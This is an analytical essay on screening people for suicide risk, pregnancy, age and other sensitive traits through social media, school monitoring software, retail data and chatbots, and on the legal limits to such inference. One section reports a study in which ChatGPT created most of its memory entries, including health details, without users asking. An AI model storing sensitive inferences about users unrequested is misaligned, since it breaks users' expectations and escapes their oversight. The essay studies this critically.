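Early versions of Facebook's software flagged too many harmless posts, such as students joking that homework made them want to die. Engineers improved it by training it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had dismissed, so it learned to predict reviewers' decisions. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, sees this as a basic flaw. In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More*, published in The Regulatory Review, he points out that Facebook did not know which users went on to attempt suicide, whereas medical researchers can look that up in patients' records. Facebook could therefore measure how often its software and its reviewers agreed, but not how often either was right.

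The number of police calls grew quickly. In late 2017, Rosen announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that automatic detection had led to over 100 wellness checks in a month. These are visits by police or other first responders to see whether someone is safe. Card counted over 1,000 in total by September 2018, and that November Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the past year's figure at about 3,500. The jump within two months may partly reflect a different way of counting.

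MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* reports that Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, cited the 3,500 calls as a sign of "how well the technology is working". But the number of calls is weak evidence of that, because false alarms increase it as well as correct alerts.

### Four police reports

The New York Times obtained four police reports on Facebook's calls. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, a man was broadcasting a suicide attempt. Two people had already phoned the police but could not say where he was. A Facebook employee described the background of the video and gave his phone's coordinates, and officers found him and took him to hospital.

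In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called the police about a man almost an hour after a neighbouring force had raised the alarm, and he had already died. In Macon, Georgia, officers found a teenager before Facebook called, and she survived.

In the Ohio report, a woman had written that she was walking home and intended to kill herself when she got there. When an officer found her, she denied having suicidal thoughts. He still believed she might harm herself and told her she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody. He drove her there for a psychiatric evaluation.

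Her denial does not prove the alert was wrong, because people in danger often hide it. But if Facebook had asked her first, she could have cleared the matter up by answering a question, which she could no longer do once the police had the warning.

Four reports are far too few to estimate how often such calls help. Facebook could have collected many more, but it told the newspaper that it did not track the outcomes of its police calls, for privacy reasons. Privacy need not prevent this, since Colorado's Safe2Tell tip line, which mostly handles worries about school students, publishes monthly totals without naming anyone. Its *S2T April Report 2026* (2026) lists 3,099 reports, which led to 1,215 notifications to parents, 572 referrals to counselling and 360 welfare checks, among other outcomes. These totals do not show how many reports were right, but they are more than Facebook has published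 about its own calls.

### Medical research or a neighbour's phone call

Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, examined the programme in *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*. CBS News reports that they wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent from the people whose data it used. According to Marks, they also proposed a separate model for each user to track changes in that person's risk over time.

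Marks agreed that Facebook should be more open but opposed the personal models. He argued that they would require a permanent mental health profile of every user and would still learn from reviewers' guesses. The second objection is especially strong, because comparing people with their own past behaviour can reduce some errors but cannot identify which earlier posts came before a suicide attempt.

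In *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction*, Marks concentrates on what happens after the police arrive. American police may enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone inside is in immediate danger. A visit can end in involuntary hospitalisation, and in countries where attempting suicide is a crime, it could lead to prosecution. Marks also fears that people will stop talking honestly about suicide online if they think a post could bring the police. Meta, Facebook's parent company, cites experts who believe that contact with people who care helps prevent suicide, so this silence could be dangerous.

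Marks identifies real risks but cannot say how common they are, since nobody has published how often these checks end in hospitalisation or violence. He notes that people are at high risk of suicide shortly after leaving hospital, and suggests that hospitalisation could therefore increase that risk. This is possible, but hospitals admit people who are already at high risk, so the high risk after discharge does not by itself show that admission causes harm.

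The legal scholar James Toomey defends Facebook in *On Social Suicide Prevention*, arguing that finding someone in immediate danger is an emergency function, not medical treatment. Friends, relatives and neighbours already call the police about people they worry about, often mistakenly, and nobody expects them to follow medical privacy law. Software that made somewhat fewer mistakes would be an improvement. Toomey had worked for the police at Cornell University, where welfare checks were a large part of the job, and knew of none that had escalated dangerously. That is reassuring about one campus but limited evidence about policing elsewhere.

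People do raise false alarms about suicide. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes how police came to Alicia Raimundo's hotel room in New York after an acquaintance reported song lyrics she had posted on Facebook. They took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours, though she wasn't struggling that day. Facebook was also under pressure to act. Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019) notes that many people had blamed the company for suicides announced or broadcast on its platform, and were demanding the kind of intervention that others now criticised.

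Toomey's comparison is reasonable, but neither side has the numbers to test it. Facebook's calls add to those from neighbours, so the important figure is how many of the additional calls reach someone in danger. A neighbour also usually knows something about the person, while the software examines enormous numbers of strangers. Toomey wanted data on suicide outcomes, but thought Facebook should continue while researchers waited for it.

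He also opposed making the programme opt-in, because people who decline are probably more likely to be suicidal, and because he thinks nobody has a right to kill themselves without interference. This is a serious argument against relying on consent in an emergency. But someone who doesn't intend to die also has an interest in not being visited by the police. Facebook could respect that interest by explaining the system clearly and letting users name a friend to contact first when there is time.

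### What Meta does now

Meta still uses the same basic process on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes how software or a user flags a post, an employee reviews it, and the company sends support information or, in serious cases, contacts the emergency services. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports over 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in the previous year.

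Parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account also receive an alert if the teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. In July 2026 Meta extended the alerts to conversations with Meta AI, its chatbot. By late October they covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to ABC15's *Interactive* (2026). An employee checks every flagged conversation before Meta alerts the parent. Meta sends the alert even if the teenager's meaning is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. It is also building a way to contact the emergency services about Meta AI users of any age who appear to be at imminent risk.

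Meta appears never to have published how often its suicide alerts are right. In 2018 it refused to share an accuracy rate, and Davis said too much detail about how the system worked might help people game it. That is a reason to keep the warning signs secret, but Meta could do so and still publish the share of its police calls in which officers found someone in danger.

Fortune (2019) reported that, of the suicide and self-injury posts Facebook acted on, the company had found 95% before users reported them. This figure compares the software's speed with that of users. It is not an accuracy rate, because it does not show how many of the people who posted were in danger or how many dangerous posts the company missed.

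Facebook also denied in 2018 that the programme was health screening, and in 2021 it added a notice that its algorithms were "not intended to diagnose or treat" any condition. But the programme counts as screening for the same reason that Apple's blood pressure alerts do, even if it leaves the diagnosis to a hospital.

### Software that reads school accounts

Many American schools buy similar monitoring from specialist companies. Gaggle, one of the largest, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). Gaggle's software scans what students write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and what they do in their school account on a personal device. It looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying and violence.

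When the software detects something, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. If they think it may be serious, they alert the school, and they phone staff if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to make a welfare check. The school decides whether to tell the parents. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, said the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases.

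NBCC (2025), an American certification body for counsellors, lists a competing product, GoGuardian Beacon, among the AI tools that monitor school devices and networks for suicide risk. In *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, a newsletter article strongly opposed to such monitoring, Jackson (2026) writes that GoGuardian records students' browsing, searches, documents and screen activity, and that its alerts in Baltimore reached school police at night and at weekends. Such software may record more about poor students, because those without their own devices have to use school computers, according to a report covered by Education Week (2021).

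Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives these totals for the 2024–25 school year:

| | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | almost 6.9 billion | |
| Items that people reviewed | over 8.7 million | 0.13% |
| Incidents reported to districts | 482,203 | 5.5% |
| Emergency phone calls | 26,855 | 5.6% |
| Lives Gaggle says it helped save | 1,088 | 4.1% |

If each incident came from a single item, reviewers looked at about 18 pieces of students' writing or images for every alert they sent. Their screening spares schools many false alarms, but strangers saw more than eight million private items that did not lead to an alert.

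### How often school alerts are wrong

Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the best evidence comes from schools' records. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 triggered by homework, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025). Gaggle's reviewers had presumably already removed the most obvious mistakes.

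One Lawrence student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Staff called members of a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had wrongly detected nudity. But district officials say the software has found dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The analysis covered every kind of alert, so the error rate for suicide alone could be higher or lower.

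In Vancouver, nearly 2,200 students, about a tenth of the district's enrolment, triggered an alert within a year. At the district's arts school, about one in four did. Bryan and Lurye found many serious alerts there, but also many false alarms over things like an essay on consent and a silly chat between friends. One girl had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. A school counsellor said that even a false alarm gave her a chance to meet a student she did not know. That benefit is real, but a school could provide it without reading students' private writing.

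These records cannot show how many students in danger the software missed. The Vancouver counsellor who described the calls to parents thought Gaggle was good at detecting suicide and self-harm, but also said students found ways around it once they knew it was flagging them. If the students most determined to hide their plans do this, the software will miss more of the students it is most important to detect.

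### What schools did with the alerts

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. The Associated Press reports the case in *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested*, which MarketBeat republished.

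Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the software, which was meant to identify problems before they reached the police. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. Under such a law, an alert sent to a school can end up with the police even if the vendor didn't intend it to.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved a life. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Without records of what doctors found and how the children fared afterwards, nobody can tell how many of the 72 hospitalisations helped.

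Alerts can also reveal things unrelated to danger. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some of which had exposed at least six students to school officials as possibly gay, transgender or struggling with their gender identity. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. Checking alerts for accuracy would not prevent this harm, because an alert can be right about self-harm and still expose something the student had good reason to hide.

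Knowing about the monitoring also changes how students behave. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, after she learned about Gaggle. This is the kind of self-censorship Marks feared on Facebook. But a student near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking used the system to ask for help because they knew a member of staff would read the messages.

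Many families do not know about the monitoring. Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, alleging that its monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. The district later replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that a federal judge ordered the district to pay over $113,000 of the students' legal fees for violating the state's open records law. A jury trial on the monitoring itself is due in January 2027.

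### Counting lives saved

Gaggle claims to have saved 1,088 lives, but its report does not explain how it decided that a student would otherwise have died. If Gaggle prevented that many deaths among six million students, about 18 in every 100,000 would have died that year without it. That is higher than the suicide rate for Americans of all ages, which is about 14 per 100,000 based on Card's figure of nearly 45,000 suicides a year, and the rate among schoolchildren is much lower than among adults. Gaggle also looks for threats of violence, so it may be counting potential victims of attacks. More probably, it is counting students whom staff reached during a crisis, many of whom would have survived anyway.

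A credible estimate of the software's effect would need a comparison group. Districts could introduce the software in random order, and researchers could compare suicides and hospital treatment for self-harm between districts that have it and districts still waiting. Suicides alone would be too rare to show a difference in most trials. Researchers would also have to count arrests, involuntary hospitalisations and students who stopped seeking help online.

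No independent study has found that school monitoring software reduces suicide or violence, according to Bryan and Lurye. In 2023, the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. But its interviews uncovered cases in which an alert had identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would have missed, K-12 Dive reports. Monitoring therefore probably helps some students, but these cases do not show whether it helps more than it harms.

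### More alerts for too few counsellors

Wilson and Jungner's third criterion requires facilities for diagnosis and treatment. Schools that monitor students often lack these, which is one reason they buy the software. *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024) describes a nationwide shortage of mental health professionals, particularly in schools, and administrators who turn to technology because they lack money and staff. Boudreaux, an ethicist at RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that without enough counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention".

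Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about the cost of one additional counsellor. One person could not look after a district of some 22,000 students, so cancelling the contract would not end the shortage of counsellors. But every false alarm takes up time that a counsellor could have spent with a student who needed help.

Schools vary greatly in their ability to respond. *Screening for Mental Health Problems in US Public Schools* surveyed 1,019 principals, of whom 40.9% said it was hard to make sure that students with anxiety or depression received appropriate care, while 38.1% said it was easy. Littleton, a Colorado district that lost six students to suicide in four years, employs someone full time to investigate alerts, according to EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District’s Warning System* (2025). That is much better than sending alerts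 to an overworked principal, but students still need treatment once the investigator finds them. It would be reasonable to require a district to show that it has both an investigator and treatment available before it turns the software on.

Schools can also screen openly for distress. *Stakeholder Attitudes Toward the Implementation of School-Based, Universal, Mental Health Screening* cites research in which school screening with clear guidelines for feedback reduced students' self-reported symptoms and improved attendance. Students who fill in a questionnaire know someone will read their answers, and the school can arrange appointments before handing it out.

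### What imminent danger can excuse

Imminent danger is a good reason to act without consent or evidence from a clinical trial, since there may be no time to get either. It can also justify many false alarms. If one urgent call in ten reached a person about to die, nine unnecessary visits might be worth it, provided that the visits were safe. A conversation with a trained counsellor is usually safe. Police visits are less predictable, and Techdirt notes that officers have sometimes arrived at such calls with their guns drawn.

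The case for intervening is strongest when someone broadcasts a suicide attempt, as in Rock Hill. The company has to infer very little, as with people who search for a way to die, and it may be the only one able to find the person. Even Marks, who wants Facebook to monitor less, makes an exception for live broadcasts.

Most alerts are not emergencies. Of the 482,203 incidents that Gaggle reported to schools, 455,348 did not lead to an emergency call, and staff would usually have had time to speak to the student first. When Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, detects a possible risk, it asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes, it asks what is happening and notifies staff once the student confirms a severe problem. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours, according to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*.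 This would not suit the most urgent cases, because a student in danger could lie and a day may be too long to wait. But it is much better than calling a student to the principal's office over an ambiguous essay.

Urgency makes the third criterion more important, because an alert only helps if someone suitable can respond. When no counsellor is available at night, the police are likely to respond instead, so a shortage of care increases the risk of the harms that Marks describes.

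Companies should still check their results after acting on urgent alerts. Facebook has been prompting police visits since 2017, long enough to find out what the officers found. A trial that withheld urgent help would be indefensible, but Meta could work with emergency services to compare police visits with visits by mental health crisis teams in places that have both. It could publish how many people were in danger, how many went to hospital against their will, and how many were alive a year later.

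## Inferences used without telling the user: Target, chatbot memory and age prediction

When a company uses an inference only to choose an advertisement or adjust an answer, the person may never find out, whereas a student who has to see the principal about an essay at least learns that software flagged her. The best-known example of such hidden use, from Target, is more than twenty years old and concerns pregnancy rather than a disease.

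### How Target scored its customers

In 2002 two marketers at the American retailer Target asked Andrew Pole, a newly hired statistician, whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant, "even if she didn't want us to know". Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a New York Times Magazine article, gives the commercial reason. New parents often change where they shop, but American birth records are usually public, so offers from many companies arrive as soon as the baby does. Target wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before its competitors knew. Pole's method had four steps:

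1. Target gave each shopper a code where it could, and linked it to her purchases, coupons, emails and credit card.
2. Women who joined Target's baby-shower registry had told the company their due dates. Pole's team looked at how their shopping changed during pregnancy. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, for example, and more calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements in the first 20 weeks.
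3. About 25 products, analysed together, gave each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date.
4. Pole scored every regular female shopper in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

The women on the registry had chosen to tell Target they were pregnant, and the company could use their data to infer pregnancy in women who had not told it. The Bing cancer models worked the same way and were trained on data from people who had announced a diagnosis.

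Target then tested mailings on a small random sample from the list. An unnamed executive told Duhigg that some women reacted badly, so the company began showing nappies next to a lawn mower and baby clothes next to wineglasses to make the selection look random. The executive said the coupons worked "as long as a pregnant woman thinks she hasn't been spied on".

The statistician Kaiser Fung suggested that Target mixed the offers because many of the women who received these booklets were not pregnant. Target never published its error rates, but a hypothetical example shows why this is plausible. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 regular female shoppers are pregnant, and that the score identifies 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 32 women who were pregnant and 48 who were not. A booklet with mixed offers would suit both groups. Both explanations for the mixture could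 be true.

### The father and his daughter

Duhigg also tells the story of a man who walked into a Target store near Minneapolis, angry that his daughter, who was still at school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cots. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise, the father said she was due in August. A Forbes headline presented this as proof that Target knew about the pregnancy before he did.

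The evidence for that is weak. The story comes from one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation, and nothing in it connects the coupons to Pole's score. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) quotes Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak at a conference and thought the connection was only implied. The girl could have been added to the mailing list by accident. Piatetsky adds that a booklet disguised with ads for lawn mowers should not have caught her father's attention. That argument is less convincing, because Duhigg does not make clear whether Target began disguising the booklets before or after the man's visit.

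The rest of the account is better supported. Pole described the pregnancy project in public in October 2010 and told Duhigg about the method himself. The account of the disguise depends on the executive's word. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements were inaccurate, but refused to say which. The article's figure of 87% for the chance that one shopper is pregnant does not measure the model's accuracy, because an employee made up that shopper as an example.

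### How a request becomes a stored memory

A chatbot receives far more personal material than a shop does. ChatGPT can keep some of it between conversations through a feature called memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference, examined what it kept. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their legal right to a copy of their data and donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries, which came from 65 of the 80. A request turned into an entry like this:

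1. The user sent a message, such as a request for bands like Nirvana.
2. The model judged that something in the message might be useful later, and passed a short sentence to an internal tool called "bio".
3. The tool stored the sentence, in this case "User likes Nirvana."
4. ChatGPT could then draw on it in later conversations.

The user had not said they liked Nirvana, though it was a reasonable guess. In another case, a man asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and the entry recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet.

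Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". Dash and colleagues therefore concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. That share may be slightly too high, since the search terms they list are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the researchers missed several requests for each one they found, most entries would still have been created without a request.

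They then had another model, GPT-4o, sort the entries by content:

| What the entry contained | Share of 2,050 entries |
|---|---|
| Personal data as European law defines it | 28% |
| Especially sensitive data, such as health or religion | 7% |
| Psychological details | 52% |

Health was the most common kind of sensitive data, and 35% of participants had some of it in memory. In its guidance at the time, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless a user asked. The 28% is approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human checkers on 74% of a sample. Agreement on psychological details was much higher, at 93%, but the category is broad. Nearly three-quarters of those entries recorded a wish or preference, and only 14% recorded an emotion. One entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

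GPT-4o judged that 77% of the entries repeated or paraphrased what the user had told ChatGPT, 14% followed logically from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the last group probably came from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not see. About a fifth of the entries went beyond what the user had written. This hardly matters when the entry is about bands, but if someone asks about the side effects of lithium because a sister takes it, the same kind of inference could lead ChatGPT to record that the user has bipolar disorder.

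A system can also infer a great deal that it never writes down. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) describes 240 generated conversations in which one model played a troubled user, based on a real health survey, and another played a chatbot. The model playing the user had instructions to treat personal details as private. A third model then tried to reconstruct the user's profile from the conversation. It recovered between 33% and 41% of the 21 attributes, and where it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Longer conversations and more distressed users did not reveal noticeably more. Simulated users may drop hints more consistently than real people, though Wang and colleagues found that theirs disclosed about as much as clients in real counselling transcripts.

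### A memory that users can only partly inspect

Dash and colleagues studied entries from an older design, which wrote individual notes during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its replacement, a background process that has combined information from many past chats since April 2025 and became the core of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. The process updates memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore" after the trip. The 96% figure does not apply to this newer design, which routinely forms memories without a request.

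Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. However, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. The current guidance also warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it. The "Don't mention this again" control reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the original chat in place, so someone who presses it after reading a wrong guess about their health may mistakenly think they have erased the guess.

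To remove something completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any file or connected email that repeats it. Dash and colleagues propose a tool that warns users what a message may reveal before they send it and suggests a less personal version. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting. In a test with 36 messages, at least 94% of the new versions linked the information less closely to the user. This protects people who want a general answer, but someone who needs advice about their own illness still has to describe it.

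### Advertising based on conversations

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, the ads ran in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. An inference about a user can now be worth money to the company that makes it, as Pole's score was to Target.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that users of the Free and Go plans may see an advertisement relevant to their current conversation. If personalisation is on, past chats and memory can also influence the choice, although OpenAI did not at first offer this in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model interprets the chat and selects candidate advertisements. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but no chats or memories.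 OpenAI says that advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI does not allow advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Its *Ad policies* defines these conversations broadly, to include any involving serious mental distress, emotional dependence on ChatGPT, grief, loneliness, severe money trouble, or a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. This is a good list, but software can keep advertisements away from a grieving person only if it recognises grief, so the rule requires OpenAI to make such inferences while restricting how it uses them.

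The exclusion was broader in February, when OpenAI ruled out advertisements near health topics in general, according to a timeline in IQVIA's *AI advertising is coming to healthcare* (2026). *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that since April OpenAI no longer blocks advertisements in medical-advice contexts by default, though it still blocks them in sensitive conversations. In a test by the marketing firm SE Ranking, advertisements appeared with about 29% of commercial health care prompts.

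OpenAI's help page rules out advertisements near a health conversation, but does not say whether a memory from that conversation can influence an advertisement in a later one. Suppose a woman asks about prenatal vitamins in March and sees no advertisement, then asks for a pasta recipe in April and sees an advertisement for prams because of the March conversation. OpenAI would have followed its placement rule but, like Target, used an inferred pregnancy to choose an advertisement. It could address this by stating that health-related memories never influence advertising.

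Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target advertisements on its social media platforms, except in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. It says it excludes conversations about health, sexual orientation or political views. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), which studied women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, notes that it remains unclear how Meta will separate out those topics. Participants worried about this kind of targeting.

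As of January 2026, Google showed advertisements in the AI summaries above search results but not in its Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Google excluded health care when it announced advertisements for AI Mode, its conversational search, in May 2025. It may since have loosened that exclusion, because SE Ranking found advertisements with 2.64% of the health care prompts it tested there. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to keep conversations with Claude free of advertising, while Microsoft uses the whole conversation in a session to select advertisements in Copilot.

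For *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered how an imagined chatbot funded by personalised advertising might harm queer users. They pointed out that someone who discloses a gambling problem could be shown casino promotions. The paper also cites research showing that advertising systems can promote conversion therapy, which claims to change a person's sexuality. A discussion among four people cannot show how often such harm happens. But better accuracy would not remove the danger, because an advertisement for conversion therapy does most harm when the system has correctly guessed the user's sexuality.

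### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Age prediction is different because its main purpose is to protect the people it flags. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, how long the account has existed, when and how they use it, and the general topics they discuss. ChatGPT shows no advertisements to users it classifies as minors.

Age prediction affects more than advertising. When OpenAI introduced its age-prediction system in January 2026, it said that accounts in the under-18 group would see less material such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play. Adults placed there by mistake could restore full access by taking a selfie for an outside identity-checking company. If a user's age was in doubt, OpenAI would apply the stricter settings.

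OpenAI's help page lists the signals but gives no error rate. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so even an accurate model would make many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in ten is a minor, and that the model correctly identifies 90% of minors but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would apply the restrictions to 108 million minors and 54 million adults, and treat 12 million minors as adults. Most errors would probably involve people close to 18, because people just under and just over that age behave similarly.

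Unlike most conditions that software tries to infer, age can be checked with an accurate second test. An identity document can confirm it in minutes, whereas someone flagged for dementia may wait months for an assessment. But the check requires the adult to give up some privacy. A person who discusses an illness with ChatGPT under an invented name may not want to show their face to keep full access, and may accept the restrictions instead.

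Appeals also correct only the error of treating adults as minors, because a fifteen-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult has no reason to report the mistake. OpenAI could publish how many users appeal successfully, which would give a minimum for the number of misclassified adults. To find out how many minors the model misclassifies, OpenAI would have to test it on people of known age.

### Criteria for something that is not a disease

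Wilson and Jungner's criteria assume a disease that doctors can treat. Being seventeen has no treatment, and neither does being gay.

Such inference can never satisfy the criteria, but that is a poor reason to reject age prediction. A shoe shop that guesses a customer's size also fails the treatment criterion, without making anyone worse off.

Ewart argues for stricter evidence when nobody has asked to be tested, and that argument applies equally to Target, which approached the women on its list unasked. A retailer would probably prefer to say that the criteria do not apply because pregnancy is not an illness, but a company would then need better evidence to warn a woman about high blood pressure than to profit from her pregnancy.

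A better approach is to ask what the treatment criterion is for, which is to make sure that finding something helps the person. For pregnancy or age, the equivalent requirement is that the operator can do something with the inference that leaves the person better off. This is stricter than it may sound:

- **Pregnancy.** By the second trimester a woman usually knows that she is pregnant, so Target's score told her nothing. She might save money on nappies, but she could have had the same coupons by joining the registry. If she had a miscarriage she did not report, the company could go on sending baby offers timed to a due date that no longer meant anything.
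- **Sexuality.** A company can do very little for a gay user that the user could not simply ask for. A correct inference can be dangerous if a parent, an employer or a hostile government sees it, as the students whom school monitoring exposed to staff discovered.
- **Age.** Restrictions benefit minors if the material they block is harmful. Some adults bear the cost, as healthy people do in any screening programme, but they can have it reversed.

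Accuracy can also make an inference about sexuality more harmful. With cancer, the person most clearly harmed is the healthy one who receives a false alarm, but a list of gay users becomes more dangerous as its positive predictive value rises. The operator should avoid inferring sexuality, or at least discard the inference.

Benefit to the person is necessary but not sufficient, because almost any company can claim to provide some. Target, for example, could point out that its customers used the coupons. The criteria that Andermann and colleagues added later include informed choice, confidentiality and respect for autonomy, which can apply even where there is no disease. One practical test of these is whether the company could explain what it is doing and keep its customers' cooperation. According to the executive, Target tested this, found that some women objected, and responded by disguising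 the mailings. Age prediction passes more easily, because OpenAI can describe it publicly without defeating its purpose. Data-protection law covers some of the same questions, but a company can consider them whether or not a law requires it.

### When an assistant may adapt without saying so

Adapting to a user without saying so is sometimes harmless and even considerate. Suppose someone is trying to fix a broken boiler at two in the morning, and their messages are getting shorter and full of mistakes. The assistant could guess that they are tired, switch to plain sentences and give one instruction at a time. If the guess is wrong, the user still gets a clear answer. Remarking that the user seems tired would be slightly intrusive and would not help with the boiler.

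This works because the change affects only how the assistant explains things, and the user can undo it by asking for more detail. The assistant also doesn't need to remember the guess. Tiredness is gone by morning, but a stored note that the user struggles with complicated explanations could lead the assistant to simplify its answers for months, and the user would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

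The case for adapting silently no longer holds when the adaptation changes what the person learns or can do. If an assistant leaves the rarer side effects out of an answer about an older man's new medicine because it suspects he is confused, he may make a worse decision without knowing that anything was left out. The case also fails when the change serves someone else, such as a higher price or an advertisement timed for when he is least careful. He can object to these changes only if he knows about them.

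The assistant can often tell the user what it has assumed. In one of OpenAI's examples of the new memory, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT says that it is planning around their need for strong air conditioning and their dislike of cramped seating. The user can then correct either assumption if it is wrong. The assistant could likewise give the man with the new medicine a short version, say that it is short, and offer the full list of side effects, without suggesting that anything is wrong with his memory.

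## Laws that forbid such inferences and laws that require them

When an assistant shortens its answer because it suspects that an older man is confused, its operator has used an inference about his health. In the European Union, the operator may need the man's explicit consent even to make that inference. New York and California require the operators of some chatbots to have a system for recognising suicidal thinking, whether or not users want it.

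### Sensitive data and explicit consent in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 9 bans the processing of certain personal data unless a listed exception applies. The ban covers data revealing race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation, but not age. "Processing" means almost anything a company does with data, including analysing it briefly before deleting it. Data about pregnancy counts as health data, so a score like Target's would fall under Article 9.

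The exception most companies can use is explicit consent. The person has to make a clear statement accepting a specific purpose, for example by ticking an empty box beside "Check my messages for signs of depression". They must know what they are agreeing to, have a real choice, and be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Accepting general terms of use is not enough. A watch owner who switches on blood pressure alerts comes close to this standard, but someone who clicks on a "Worried you have it?" advertisement does not.

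### A partner's name as sensitive data

The leading ruling on inference, described in Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, concerns a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including information about a spouse, cohabitee or partner. An ethics commission published the declarations online and sanctioned one man who did not file his. He went to court, and the Lithuanian judges asked the EU's highest court whether such publication was lawful.

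If a man's declaration names another man as his partner, readers can infer his probable sexual orientation, even though the partner's name is not sensitive in itself. In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data. Pinsent Masons' *EU court* explains that Article 9 therefore covers data from which someone can learn a sensitive fact by comparison or deduction.

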